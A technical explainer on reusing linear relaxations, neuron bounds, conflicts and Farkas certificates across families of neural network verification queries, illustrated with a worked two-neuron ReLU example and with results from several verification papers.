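# Reusing linear relaxations and infeasibility certificates across neural network verification queries

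## How a verifier answers one query, and why queries come in families

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained network does on every input in some region. A typical statement about an image classifier is that the label of a given photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Testing cannot establish this, because the region contains too many images. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole region at once and tries either to prove the statement or to find an image in the region that gets a different label.

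This is slow, and people usually ask a verifier hundreds or thousands of queries about the same network or slightly different versions of it. Most verifiers start each query from scratch. Several research groups have asked how much of the work a verifier could reuse. The candidates are objects it builds while answering a query, such as bounds on a neuron or a proof that one case is impossible.

### One query and its two answers

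A verification query consists of a network, an input region and an unsafe output region. The verifier must determine whether any input in the region gives an unsafe output. The answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") if such an input exists. That input is called a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. The answer is UNSAT if no such input exists, which means that the property holds. Newcomers tend to find this confusing because the negative answer is the desired one. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses the same convention. A specification there describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

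Most work on reuse concerns networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs a = max(z, 0). A ReLU therefore has an active phase, where a = z, and an inactive phase, where a = 0. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and solving a linear program answers the query quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that the problem is NP-complete even when the property consists only of upper and lower bounds on the inputs and outputs, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

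A complete verifier always decides the query if it has enough time. An incomplete one gives up that guarantee for speed and may answer "unknown", but when it answers UNSAT, the property holds. An incomplete verifier typically leaves only bounds and sets of values for later queries to reuse, while a complete one usually leaves a search tree as well.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the machinery. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and the output

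y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let both inputs range over [−e, e], and call the output unsafe if y is at least 2.5. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the inputs of the two ReLUs, and a₁ and a₂ for their outputs. We can find the exact answer by hand from the four activation cases. The output y is 2x₁ if both neurons are active, x₁ + x₂ if only the first is, x₁ − x₂ if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. In every case y is at most 2e, and the input (e, 0) reaches that bound, so the query is UNSAT for every e below 1.25 and SAT from 1.25 upwards.

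### Putting a triangle around a ReLU

A verifier first needs bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the input of each ReLU. Interval arithmetic adds the smallest values that the terms can take to get l, and the largest to get u. In the example, this gives −2e ≤ z ≤ 2e for both z₁ and z₂. If l is at least zero, the neuron is active throughout the region, and if u is at most zero, it is inactive throughout. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) and other recent work describe such bounds as implying a phase, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a neuron stable. A linear equation describes a stable neuron exactly, so it makes the query no harder. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. Both neurons in the example are unstable for every positive e.

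For an unstable neuron the verifier settles for a linear relaxation: a set of linear constraints that every true behaviour of the network satisfies, along with some behaviours that the network cannot show. The usual one goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Plot a against z between l and u. The graph of the ReLU is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to the origin and then up to (u, u), and the smallest convex shape containing it is the triangle with those three corners. Two of its sides are a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The third joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so it rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives

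a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, because any tighter shape either fails to cover the function or is not convex (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is zero and the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum error shrinks as either bound approaches zero, which is why verifiers put so much effort into computing tight bounds.

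In the example l = −2e and u = 2e, so the top side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + e. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2e = x₁ + 2e ≤ 3e,

against a true maximum of 2e. The relaxation alone therefore proves the property while 3e is below 2.5, that is, for e up to about 0.83. Between there and 1.25 the property is true but the relaxation cannot show it, and an incomplete verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown".

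For deeper networks, the verifier repeats the same step layer by layer. Bounds on one layer give triangles, and the triangles give bounds on the next layer, until the verifier reaches the output. This is called bound propagation. Ehlers tightened the bounds by solving two linear programs per variable, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. Faster tools keep a single line underneath each ReLU, a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out. With one line above and one below, the verifier can bound the output by substituting backwards through the layers, without a solver. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025, does this on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. The option that takes the least computation is called a box,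 which stores an interval for each neuron and nothing about how neurons depend on one another.

Before tightening, Ehlers's procedure adds the property itself to the constraints. At e = 1.2, the constraints y ≥ 2.5 and y ≤ x₁ + 2.4 together force x₁ ≥ 0.1, so neither ReLU input can fall below −1.1. Redrawing the triangles with that lower bound reduces the upper bound on y from 3.6 to about 3.15. This matters for reuse because the tighter bounds hold only for inputs that could still be counterexamples to this particular query. The search that follows uses the plain interval bounds.

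### Splitting into cases

Complete verifiers use branch and bound to recover the precision that the relaxation loses. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a verifier that alternates between tightening bounds and splitting the query into smaller ones, and declares the original query SAT if and only if one of the smaller queries is SAT. Verifiers usually split on the phase of an unstable neuron. The neuron is then linear in each half, so its triangle relaxation is no longer needed.

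When e = 1.2, the true maximum is 2.4, but the relaxation at the root gives an upper bound of 3.6. The root stays open, so the verifier splits on the first neuron.

Suppose that neuron is inactive. Then a₁ = 0 and y = a₂, which is at most z₂/2 + 1.2 by the second triangle. Since z₂ is at most 2.4, so is y. Unsafe outputs begin at 2.5, so the verifier can close this branch without deciding the phase of the second neuron.

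Now suppose the first neuron is active. Its output is exactly x₁ + x₂, but the second neuron still has its triangle, and

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2,

which reaches 3.6 when both inputs are 1.2. The split has gained nothing on this side, and the verifier has to split again. With both neurons active, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.4. With the first active and the second inactive, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.4. Both branches close, none remains open, and the answer is UNSAT.

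The search tree has five nodes, three of them leaves, whereas enumerating every combination of phases would give four cases. The saving is small here, but in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, closing one branch near the root can eliminate a huge number of combinations. The tree can still grow exponentially, and its size depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits on at each step.

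Each closed leaf also yields a conflict, which is a set of phases that no counterexample to the query can have together. The three conflicts here are {first inactive}, {first active, second active} and {first active, second inactive}. The negation of a conflict is a conflict clause. The clause for the leaf where the first neuron is inactive is "the first neuron is active", and every counterexample would have to satisfy it. NeuralSAT, which came second at VNN-COMP 2025, learns such clauses during a single run, as programs for Boolean satisfiability have long done. Kaulen and colleagues report that on smaller networks the third-placed tool, PyRAT, can split the input region instead of splitting on phases.

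### Certificates for a closed branch

A verifier closes a branch by showing that a set of linear constraints has no solution. When there is no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof. Each inequality can be multiplied by a non-negative number so that, when the results are added, every variable cancels and leaves a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −0.1. These multipliers are called a Farkas certificate. An equation counts as two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier can have either sign.

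The certificates for the three leaves at e = 1.2 are short enough to write out. Each also puts a multiplier of 1 on the unsafe condition y ≥ 2.5 and uses the equations from its leaf's phases.

| Leaf | Multipliers on the other inequalities | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| First inactive | 1 on a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.2; ½ on x₁ ≤ 1.2; ½ on −x₂ ≤ 1.2 | 2.5 ≤ 2.4 |
| Both active | 2 on x₁ ≤ 1.2 | 2.5 ≤ 2.4 |
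| First active, second inactive | 1 on x₁ ≤ 1.2; 1 on x₂ ≤ 1.2 | 2.5 ≤ 2.4 |

Only the leaf where the first neuron is inactive uses a triangle relaxation, because that leaf closed while the second neuron was still unstable. The other two leaves use the input bounds and exact equations.

The multipliers come from a linear-programming solver, which can produce them during its ordinary work. Checking them takes multiplication and addition. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that the same leaf may have several certificates. These need not use the same constraints.

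Someone reading an existing tool's code will probably find a more compact form. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes the network as a system of equations Ax = 0 with a lower and an upper bound on every variable, and stores one number per equation. Any solution must make the sum of the equations, weighted by these numbers, equal zero, so there is no solution if the bounds keep that sum below zero. In the paper's two-neuron example, the sum is at most −1 on the branch where the split neuron is active. The tool doesn't need to store the multipliers on the bounds, because the coefficients of the weighted sum determine them.

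A counterexample is enough to prove a SAT answer. The full proof of an UNSAT answer is the search tree with a certificate at every leaf. It may also include lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived during the search, each with its own proof.

### Where families of queries come from

People normally find the largest safe radius around an input, meaning the largest perturbation that leaves the output acceptable, by repeated verification. On the example network, a binary search over e between 0 and 2 tries 1 (UNSAT), 1.5 (SAT), 1.25 (SAT), 1.125 (UNSAT), 1.1875 (UNSAT) and so on towards 1.25. The queries share the same network and unsafe region and differ only in the size of the input square. Elsaleh and colleagues ran such a search on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, to a precision of 0.001. Halving an interval of width 1 to that precision takes ten queries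 per digit.

When a query is too hard, splitting its input region produces a family of queries. Elsaleh and colleagues tested a procedure that splits the region in half along its widest dimension when a query runs out of time, then treats each half as a new query with a longer time limit. Their queries came from a training loop for spacecraft docking, in which one network learns a certificate that the controller will reach its goal and avoid unsafe states. The loop issued 680 queries, and 491 of them needed at least one split.

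Formal explanations also produce families of queries. A formal explanation is a small set of pixels that guarantees the classifier's label, however the other pixels change. The search for one starts with every pixel held at its original value, frees groups of pixels, and uses the verifier each time to check whether the label can now change. If it can, or if the query times out, the search returns some of the freed pixels to their original values and runs another query.

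The largest families come from attacks that change only part of an image. If an attacker may repaint any 2 × 2 patch of a 28 × 28 pixel MNIST image, the patch can go in 27 × 27 = 729 places, and each place is a separate query. Das and colleagues used 729 queries per MNIST image and 1,024 per image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. If the attacker may instead change any three pixels, there are more than 80 million queries for one MNIST image. Verifiers reduce this number by checking larger sets of pixels, because a proof for a set covers all of its subsets, but Das and colleagues still capped their workload at 75,000 queries per image. Rotations and changes of contrast or brightness give smaller families, usually made by splitting the range of angles or settings into many pieces, with one query for each.

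In all of these cases the network stays fixed. In others, developers retrain the network, prune it, or round its weights to fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run, and then ask whether the old property still holds. According to Elsaleh and colleagues, most earlier work on incremental verification dealt with such changes to the network. The network also changes in the docking example, where the loop retrains the certificate network whenever the verifier finds a counterexample.

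A query is a refinement of an earlier one if it uses the same network and its input region and unsafe output region both lie inside those of the earlier query. For example, reducing a query's radius produces a refinement, and so does restricting the query to half of its input region. Queries about patches in different places are not refinements of each other.

### What a verifier computes and then discards

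By the time it answers the example query at e = 1.2, a complete verifier has built, or could have built at little extra cost, all of the following:

- bounds on the input of every ReLU, here −2.4 to 2.4 for both;
- the linear relaxation that follows from those bounds, with any slopes it has tuned;
- the set of values that can reach each layer, here a box with a₁ and a₂ both between 0 and 2.4;
- the search tree, which records the neurons it split on and the order of the splits;
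- a conflict for every closed leaf;
- a Farkas certificate for every closed leaf, and the lemmas behind any tightened bounds.

The set of values at a layer is useful only if the verifier has proved that the rest of the network is safe for every value in the set. A stored set of this kind is called a template, and the subsumption rate is the share of new queries whose values at that layer fall inside a stored template. The box above would not qualify because it allows y to reach 4.8. At e = 0.6, the box runs from 0 to 1.2 in each direction and y cannot exceed 2.4, so the verifier could store it.

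Verifiers ordinarily discard all of this when the call returns. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) criticizes incomplete verifiers for repeating their layer-by-layer propagation from scratch for each image and each perturbation. Elsaleh and colleagues made the same criticism of complete verifiers five years later. Certificates are even scarcer, because most tools never record them. According to the PICID paper, only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. The competition gives developers little reason to change this. Each entrant supplies a script that runs its tool on one instance, made up of one network, one specification and one time limit. The score is a sum over instances, so a tool that was no faster on its first query but much faster on its hundredth would gain nothing.

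### How large the networks are

Studies of reuse have used small networks. Fischer and colleagues introduce their method on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. In their radius experiment, Elsaleh and colleagues used an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, and they also used a convolutional network for traffic signs. Das and colleagues used networks of 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. None of these studies involves a language model. When Albarghouthi surveyed incomplete verifiers in 2021, they had handled networks of up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers, so the networks in studies of reuse are well below the largest size that verifiers can handle.

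Even small problems can be hard for a complete verifier. Without reuse, the verifier in the radius experiment finished only 160 of the 1,000 digits within its time limit, at an average of 315.6 seconds per digit. The incomplete verifiers that Das and colleagues timed needed roughly 3,000 to 9,000 seconds for 750,000 queries, or about 4 to 12 milliseconds each. A cache lookup can therefore take several seconds and still be worthwhile for the complete verifier, but for an incomplete one it must take only a fraction of those few milliseconds.

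## Which earlier results remain valid when the query changes

A stored result is safe to reuse only if it is still true for the new query. A cache designer therefore needs to know whether the input region has shrunk or grown, whether the unsafe output region has changed, and whether the weights are the same. The direction of the change matters much more than how close the queries are.

### What survives refinement

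A query q₂ refines a query q₁ when both concern the same network f, and q₂'s input region X₂ and unsafe output region Y₂ lie inside q₁'s corresponding regions, X₁ and Y₁. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that every conflict for q₁ is then also a conflict for q₂.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a conflict for q₁, such as "neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive", is not a conflict for q₂. Then q₂ has a counterexample x that puts the two neurons in those phases. Because X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁, x lies in X₁ and f(x) lies in Y₁, so x is also a counterexample to q₁. The network is the same in both queries, so x puts the neurons in the same phases in q₁, which contradicts the fact that q₁ has no counterexample with those phases.

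The argument fails if any part of the definition is missing, but it also applies to stored facts that aren't about phases. Any statement of the form "every counterexample to q₁ has this feature" remains valid under refinement, including bounds that the verifier tightened using the property. A query can also reuse facts from several earlier queries at once, as long as it refines each of them.

If the set of phases is empty, the theorem reduces to the fact that any refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT, so there is no need to run a verifier on the refinement. Inheriting conflicts is therefore useful only when the earlier query ended in SAT or ran out of time. All three applications that Elsaleh and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Their input splitting starts after a timeout, and their search for explanations passes conflicts on only after a SAT answer or a timeout.

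In the binary search for the largest safe radius, a query may inherit conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii, because those are the ones it refines. On the example network, the query at 1.1875 may therefore inherit from the queries at 1.5 and 1.25, which were both SAT. It may not inherit from those at 1 or 1.125, although the verifier completed proofs for them. After an UNSAT answer, the search moves only to larger radii, so no later query can inherit the conflicts behind that answer.

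Counterexamples travel the other way. If q₂ refines q₁, any counterexample to q₂ is also one to q₁.

### Carrying a conflict the wrong way

The three conflicts from the example query at e = 1.2 together exclude every combination of phases. If a cache supplied them as clauses to the query at e = 1.3, a SAT solver would find them unsatisfiable, and the verifier would return UNSAT without computing any bounds. That result would be wrong, because the input (1.3, 0) lies in the region and gives y = 2.6, above the unsafe threshold of 2.5.

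In fact all three conflicts are false at the new radius:

| Old conflict | Input with those phases | Inputs to the two ReLUs | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inactive | (1.28, −1.3) | −0.02 and 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Both active | (1.3, 0) | 1.3 and 1.3 | 2.6 |
| First active, second inactive | (1.28, 1.3) | 2.58 and −0.02 | 2.58 |

This kind of mistake always biases the verifier towards declaring a network safe, and a wrong UNSAT answer gives users nothing to check unless the verifier also produces a proof.

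The same mistake is possible without any change of radius. Suppose the square for e = 1.3 is split into a left half, with x₁ ≤ 0, and a right half. On the left half y never exceeds 1.3, so every set of phases is a conflict there, including the three in the table. All three inputs in the table lie in the right half. Neither half refines the other, so neither may inherit the other's conflicts. The splitting procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues avoids this mistake by passing conflicts from a region to its two halves but never between the halves.

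Integer programming solvers have the same problem with cuts, which are extra linear constraints that exclude fractional solutions but keep every feasible integer solution. Cheng and Yan (2020) observed in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* that cuts become invalid when the input region grows.

### Relaxations that are too loose or too tight

Suppose the cache holds neuron bounds from e = 1.3, where each ReLU input lies between −2.6 and 2.6, and the new query has e = 1.2. The old bounds are still true, because the larger square contains the smaller one. They give a top side of a ≤ z/2 + 1.3 for each triangle, and so

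y ≤ x₁ + 2.6 ≤ 3.8,

where fresh bounds would give 3.6. If unsafe outputs began at 3.7, the fresh relaxation would prove the property at the root and the old one would not. An incomplete verifier would then answer "unknown" to a query that it could have proved without the cache, and a complete one would have to split. The remedy is to compute cheap fresh bounds anyway and keep the tighter of the two for each neuron, which is sound because both are true. Old bounds can win this comparison if the verifier originally obtained them with an expensive method, such as solving two linear programs per neuron.

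When e increases, the old bounds are wrong. The bounds computed at e = 1.2 put each ReLU input between −2.4 and 2.4. At e = 1.3, the network input (1.3, 1.3) gives the first ReLU an input of 2.6 and the network an output of 2.6. This input is a real counterexample, and the old bounds exclude it.

A developer who tests the cache by comparing only final answers can miss such a bug. Here the old bounds give y ≤ x₁ + 2.4 ≤ 3.7 at the root, so the verifier splits. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, the old triangle gives y ≤ 2.4, and the verifier closes the branch even though it contains the counterexample (1.28, −1.3). The verifier then searches the branch where both ReLUs are active, finds the counterexample (1.3, 0), and correctly answers SAT.

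Old bounds may still be useful for a larger input region if the verifier checks them first. Cheng and Yan start from a proof that stores one set per layer, S₁ to Sₙ. Each layer maps every value in its set into the next set, and the last set contains only safe outputs. If the first two layers map the enlarged input region into S₂, the rest of the old proof still holds.

Cheng and Yan give an example in which the stored range of a second-layer neuron is 0 to 12, for two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. When the upper input limit rises to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives the neuron a range of 0 to 12.4. This exceeds the stored range, so a simple comparison can't show that the old proof still holds. But interval arithmetic treats the first-layer neurons as independent, and two of them cannot both be large at once. An exact encoding of just those two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, which is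 within the stored range, so the old proof remains valid. Cheng and Yan tried this method on the dense layers of a lane-following network for a one-tenth-scale vehicle. In four cases with an enlarged input region, the new check took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. The property held in all four, so these figures don't include the time needed to restart verification after a failed check.

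A cruder check uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. In another of their examples, the constant is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, so the output can change by at most 2. The old output range of 1 to 8 widens to −1 to 10, which is still inside the safe range of −10 to 10.

A verifier can also prepare for later growth in the input region by proving a larger region than the current query needs, as Wei and Liu (2021) do in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. In their example, the query covers inputs from −5 to −1 and allows outputs from −2 to 12. The verifier checks inputs from −6 to 0 instead and finds outputs between 0 and 12. When the input region later becomes −6 to −1, the verifier only has to confirm that the new interval lies inside the one already proved. Enlarging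 the region loosens the relaxation, so the added margin must be small enough for the proof to succeed.

Templates avoid the problem because their validity doesn't depend on the input region. The soundness theorem of Fischer and colleagues requires only that every value in the template leads to a safe output and that the propagation up to that layer is sound. In the example network, the template is the box from e = 0.6, in which both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 1.2. A new query with x₁ between −3 and −2 and x₂ between −1 and 1 doesn't overlap the old square, but both ReLU inputs are at most −1. Both outputs are therefore zero, which is inside the template, so the new query is UNSAT.

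Each new query must still pass the containment test. At e = 0.62 the ReLU outputs reach 1.24 and the test fails, although y could not exceed 2.48 even if both outputs were 1.24. So a failed test does not settle the query, and the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

### Rechecking a Farkas certificate

A conflict on its own gives no way to find out whether it still holds for a larger region. A Farkas certificate does, because anyone can redo its arithmetic with the new numbers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, works through a case with one input x between 0 and 1. The two ReLU outputs are a₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and a₂ = ReLU(½ − x), the network's output is y = a₁ − a₂, and the query asks whether y can reach 1.1. The certificate puts a multiplier of 1 on each of four inequalities:

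- a₁ ≤ 1
- −a₂ ≤ 0
- y − a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0
- −y ≤ −1.1

The left sides cancel and the right sides add up to −0.1, which leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1.

Extending the input region to 1.025 raises the bound on a₁ to 1.05 and changes nothing else, so the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.05. This is still a contradiction, so the proof holds for the larger region. If the region extends to 1.1, the bound on a₁ is 1.2 and the sum is 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true, so the multipliers no longer prove the property. In this case the property is false, since x = 1.1 gives y = 1.2.

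In general, the constraints can be written as Av ≤ b, where v collects all the variables. A certificate is a vector λ of non-negative numbers with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. If the new query changes only the right-hand sides, from b to b′, the variables still cancel, and the checker only has to confirm that λᵀb′ < 0. Relaxing a bound by some amount increases the sum by that amount times the bound's multiplier. In this example, the certificate remains valid as long as the total increase is less than 0.1. Gokavarapu shows that checking both conditions in full takes time proportional to the number of non-zero entries in A, for numbers of a given size.

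The recheck is sound only if the new right-hand sides are valid bounds for the new query. The value 1.05 came from propagating the enlarged region through the network. If the recheck reused the cached bound of 1, it would accept the certificate for any region.

On the two-neuron network, each of the three leaf certificates from e = 1.2 becomes 2.5 ≤ 2e when rechecked with the radius left as e. This is a contradiction for every e below 1.25, which is the entire range in which the property is true. The stored tree therefore proves the property at e = 1.24 without any search, whereas refinement alone would not allow any conflict from e = 1.2 to be reused at a larger radius. The threshold can also vary: if unsafe outputs begin at t, the sums become t ≤ 2e, so at e = 1.2 the same tree proves the property for every t above 2.4.

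Certificates are not always this durable, and one that fails says little about the property. In an example from the PICID paper by Isac and colleagues, three inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃ range from 0 to 1. One ReLU receives i₁ − i₂ and another receives 2i₂ + i₃. The output o is the second ReLU's output minus the first's, and it is unsafe at −2 or below. On the branch where the first ReLU is active, the published certificate combines the network's equations into

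i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + d₁ − d₂ + o = 0,

where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which each ReLU's output exceeds its input. On this branch d₁ is zero, and d₂ is never negative. The left side is therefore at most 1 − 2 = −1, so it cannot equal zero.

Suppose that every input range now grows by δ at both ends. The maximum becomes −1 + 5δ, and the certificate fails once δ reaches 0.2. But the branch stays safe until δ reaches 0.5. A different certificate for the same branch leaves out the second ReLU's input and uses only the fact that its output f₂ is at least zero:

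i₁ − i₂ − f₂ + d₁ + o = 0.

The maximum for this certificate also starts at −1, but it grows only to −1 + 2δ, so the certificate remains valid until δ reaches 0.5. The two certificates work equally well for the original query, but if regions are expected to grow, the better one to cache is the one with smaller multipliers on the bounds that will move.

The new query may change A as well as b, because the slope of a triangle's top side depends on the neuron's bounds. In the two-neuron example at e = 1.2, suppose x₁ is restricted to the range 0 to 1.2. The second ReLU's input now lies between −1.2 and 2.4, and the top side changes from a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1.2 to a₂ ≤ 2z₂/3 + 0.8. The old multipliers for the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive now leave a remainder of (x₁ − x₂)/6, so a checker that requires λᵀA = 0 will reject the certificate. The remainder is at most 0.4, and using this bound in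 the sum again gives the contradiction 2.5 ≤ 2.4. Alternatively, the verifier can keep the old triangle, which is still valid because the new region lies inside the old one.

Gokavarapu permits reuse of a cached certificate only if the set of constraint rows has not changed, which is safe but stricter than necessary. Isac and colleagues' format makes repairing a certificate automatic, because any leftover variable enters the weighted sum with its current bound.

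Some of the bounds behind a certificate may be lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* notes that a bound derived from the shape of a ReLU generally needs its own proof step, because no linear combination captures it. A recheck has to confirm these lemmas before the certificates that rely on them. The lemma in the PICID example is that the second ReLU's input, 2i₂ + i₃, is never negative, so that neuron is always active. This lemma fails for any δ above zero. The certificate for the active branch is unaffected because it doesn't use the lemma, and PICID removes unused lemmas from its proofs.

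### What a learned fact depends on

A certificate depends only on the constraints with non-zero multipliers, so its conditions can be read directly from it. The certificate published for the PICID example uses the upper limit of i₁ and the lower limits of i₂ and i₃. If the region grows only at the opposite ends of these ranges, the certificate remains valid without recalculation. A bound or conflict stored on its own doesn't include this information, so the cache must store its conditions with it.

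The property is the condition people are most likely to forget. At e = 1.2, tightening with the unsafe condition y ≥ 2.5 in the constraints gave x₁ ≥ 0.1. Suppose the verifier caches this bound as if it held for the whole region, and the next query is whether y can be 0.1 or less for the same region and weights. Every ReLU output is at least as large as its input, so y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, and the cached bound implies y ≥ 0.2. The verifier then returns UNSAT at the root, which is wrong because the input (0, 0) gives y = 0.

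Verifiers routinely include the property in their constraints. Gokavarapu's procedure for a search node, for example, adds the negated safety property to the constraint store before it tightens any bounds. That is the right choice for a single query, but if a later query has a different property, any earlier bound might depend on the old property. A verifier can check for this dependence if it keeps the multipliers that justify each bound. A bound holds for every input in the region if its derivation gives the property a multiplier of zero and uses no lemma that relied on the property.

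A fact may also hold for only part of the region. Gokavarapu requires a shared lemma to be valid over the whole input domain, and gives a rule for combining bounds from two halves: if y ≤ 0 on one half and y ≤ 1 on the other, then y ≤ 1 on both. According to the theorem, the combined bound can also be reused globally. This is correct in the paper's example, where the two halves make up the entire domain. If they make up only a subregion, the combined bound is valid only in that subregion.

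Splits on phases limit a fact's validity in the same way. In their 2022 paper on proof production, Isac and colleagues attach each lemma to a node of the search tree and apply it only at that node and its descendants. Certificates remain valid further down the tree because each step down only adds constraints, which is also why conflicts remain valid under refinement. To use such a lemma elsewhere, a cache has to store the phases fixed above it as conditions.

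Changing the weights invalidates facts less predictably. In the two-neuron network at e = 1.2, suppose the weight on the first ReLU's output increases from 1 to 1.1. The input (1.2, 0) now gives 2.52, which breaks the conflict {first active, second active}, and (1.1, 1.2) gives 2.53, which breaks {first active, second inactive}. The conflict {first inactive} still holds because the changed weight multiplies zero on that branch. Rechecking the three certificates with the new weight distinguishes these cases, whereas refinement can't be used to do so because it requires the network to be the same.

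Reusing a conflict can cause problems because it refers to neurons by number. A verifier that simplifies the network before each query may remove or renumber neurons differently each time. PICID avoids this when it divides a query among parallel workers. The workers do no further preprocessing, so a given Boolean variable stands for the same neuron in all of them.

The order of splits can be reused without checking that it is still valid, because it is not a claim about the network. Splitting on any neuron gives two cases that together cover every possibility, so a bad choice slows verification but cannot make the answer wrong. Wei and Liu rely on this to reuse old splits of the input region. In their example, the verifier had cut the region from −5 to 3 at −1. When the region grows to run from −6 to 3, they keep the cut, recompute the piece from −6 to −1, and reuse the result for the piece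 from −1 to 3. A cache should store the position of the cut, because reusing the two old pieces would leave the inputs from −6 to −5 unexamined.

Each case in the table below changes only one thing about the query. "New property" means that the new unsafe region does not lie inside the old one. If the new region does lie inside the old one and the rest of the query is unchanged, the new query is a refinement and every stored fact remains valid. "Recheck" means that the item is valid if a recheck succeeds, and "hint" means that it may guide the search but cannot close a branch.

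| Stored item | Smaller region | Larger region | New property | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the region alone | Valid, but may be loose | Recheck | Valid | Recheck |
| Bounds tightened with the property | Valid, but may be loose | Hint | Hint | Hint |
| Template | Valid | Valid | Recheck the later layers | Recheck the later layers if their weights changed |
| Conflict without a certificate | Valid | Hint | Hint | Hint |
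| Farkas certificate | Valid with its old constraints | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |
| Split order | Hint | Hint | Hint | Hint |

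## Reusing linear relaxations and intermediate bounds

Neuron bounds and relaxations are the easiest results to reuse, because every verifier computes them anyway and most remain valid when the input region shrinks. With templates, an incomplete verifier can skip the last layers of a network on many queries about the same image. Within a single branch-and-bound run, a verifier can also pass bounds, solver states and linear constraints from each case to the smaller cases it splits into.

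### Building a template

Fischer and colleagues call their use of templates proof sharing. It relies on the fact that quite different changes to the same image can produce neuron ranges that lie one inside the other. For example, one query lets the pixels in a 2 × 2 patch take any value, while another lets every pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither input region contains the other. Fischer and colleagues propagated both through a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, using 1,000 MNIST images with two random patch positions each. The neuron ranges for the patch lay inside those for the small change in 61% of cases at the first layer and 83% at the fifth.

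They suggest two reasons for this. Bounds get looser from layer to layer, so the stored query's ranges grow and can contain the ranges of other queries. Networks also turn pixel values into more general features in later layers, and similar images end up with similar neuron values. Looser bounds make matches more likely, but they also make the property harder to prove.

The method has five steps:

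1. Let every pixel of the image change by up to ε, and use binary search to find a large ε for which the verifier can still prove the label.
2. Propagate that region to a chosen layer k and record the range of each neuron there. These ranges form a box.
3. Scale the box about its centre, again by binary search, to find the largest version for which the verifier can prove that the remaining layers give only safe outputs. Store this box as the template.
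4. Propagate each new query as far as layer k and compare its neuron ranges with the template.
5. If every range fits inside, answer UNSAT. Otherwise continue through the remaining layers as usual.

In the two-neuron network, where outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, the template from e = 0.6 bounds both ReLU outputs between 0 and 1.2. The query at e = 0.62 doesn't match it because its ReLU outputs reach 1.24. Scaling the box by 1.08 widens both ranges to between −0.048 and 1.248. The network's output is then at most 2.496, so the larger box is still safe, and the query now matches.

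Scaling can also make a template match fewer queries. The triangle relaxation proves the property at e = 0.8, where y is at most 2.4, so the verifier could well choose that radius in step 1. The box at the ReLU outputs then runs from 0 to 1.6 in each direction. This box allows y = 3.2 because it omits the constraint that both outputs can be large only when x₁ is large, so the verifier has to shrink it. Scaling by 0.56 lowers the upper bounds to 1.248 but raises the lower bounds to 0.352, and the template can no longer match any query in which either neuron might be inactive. Lowering only the upper bounds would have kept those queries. A cache designer could avoid this loss by first checking which bounds need tightening to prove the property.

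### Why the stored shape is a box

Fischer and colleagues propagate queries with DeepZ, a verifier that represents the values at each layer by a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix, and each entry of e ranges from −1 to 1. Neurons that share entries of e vary together, so a zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards.

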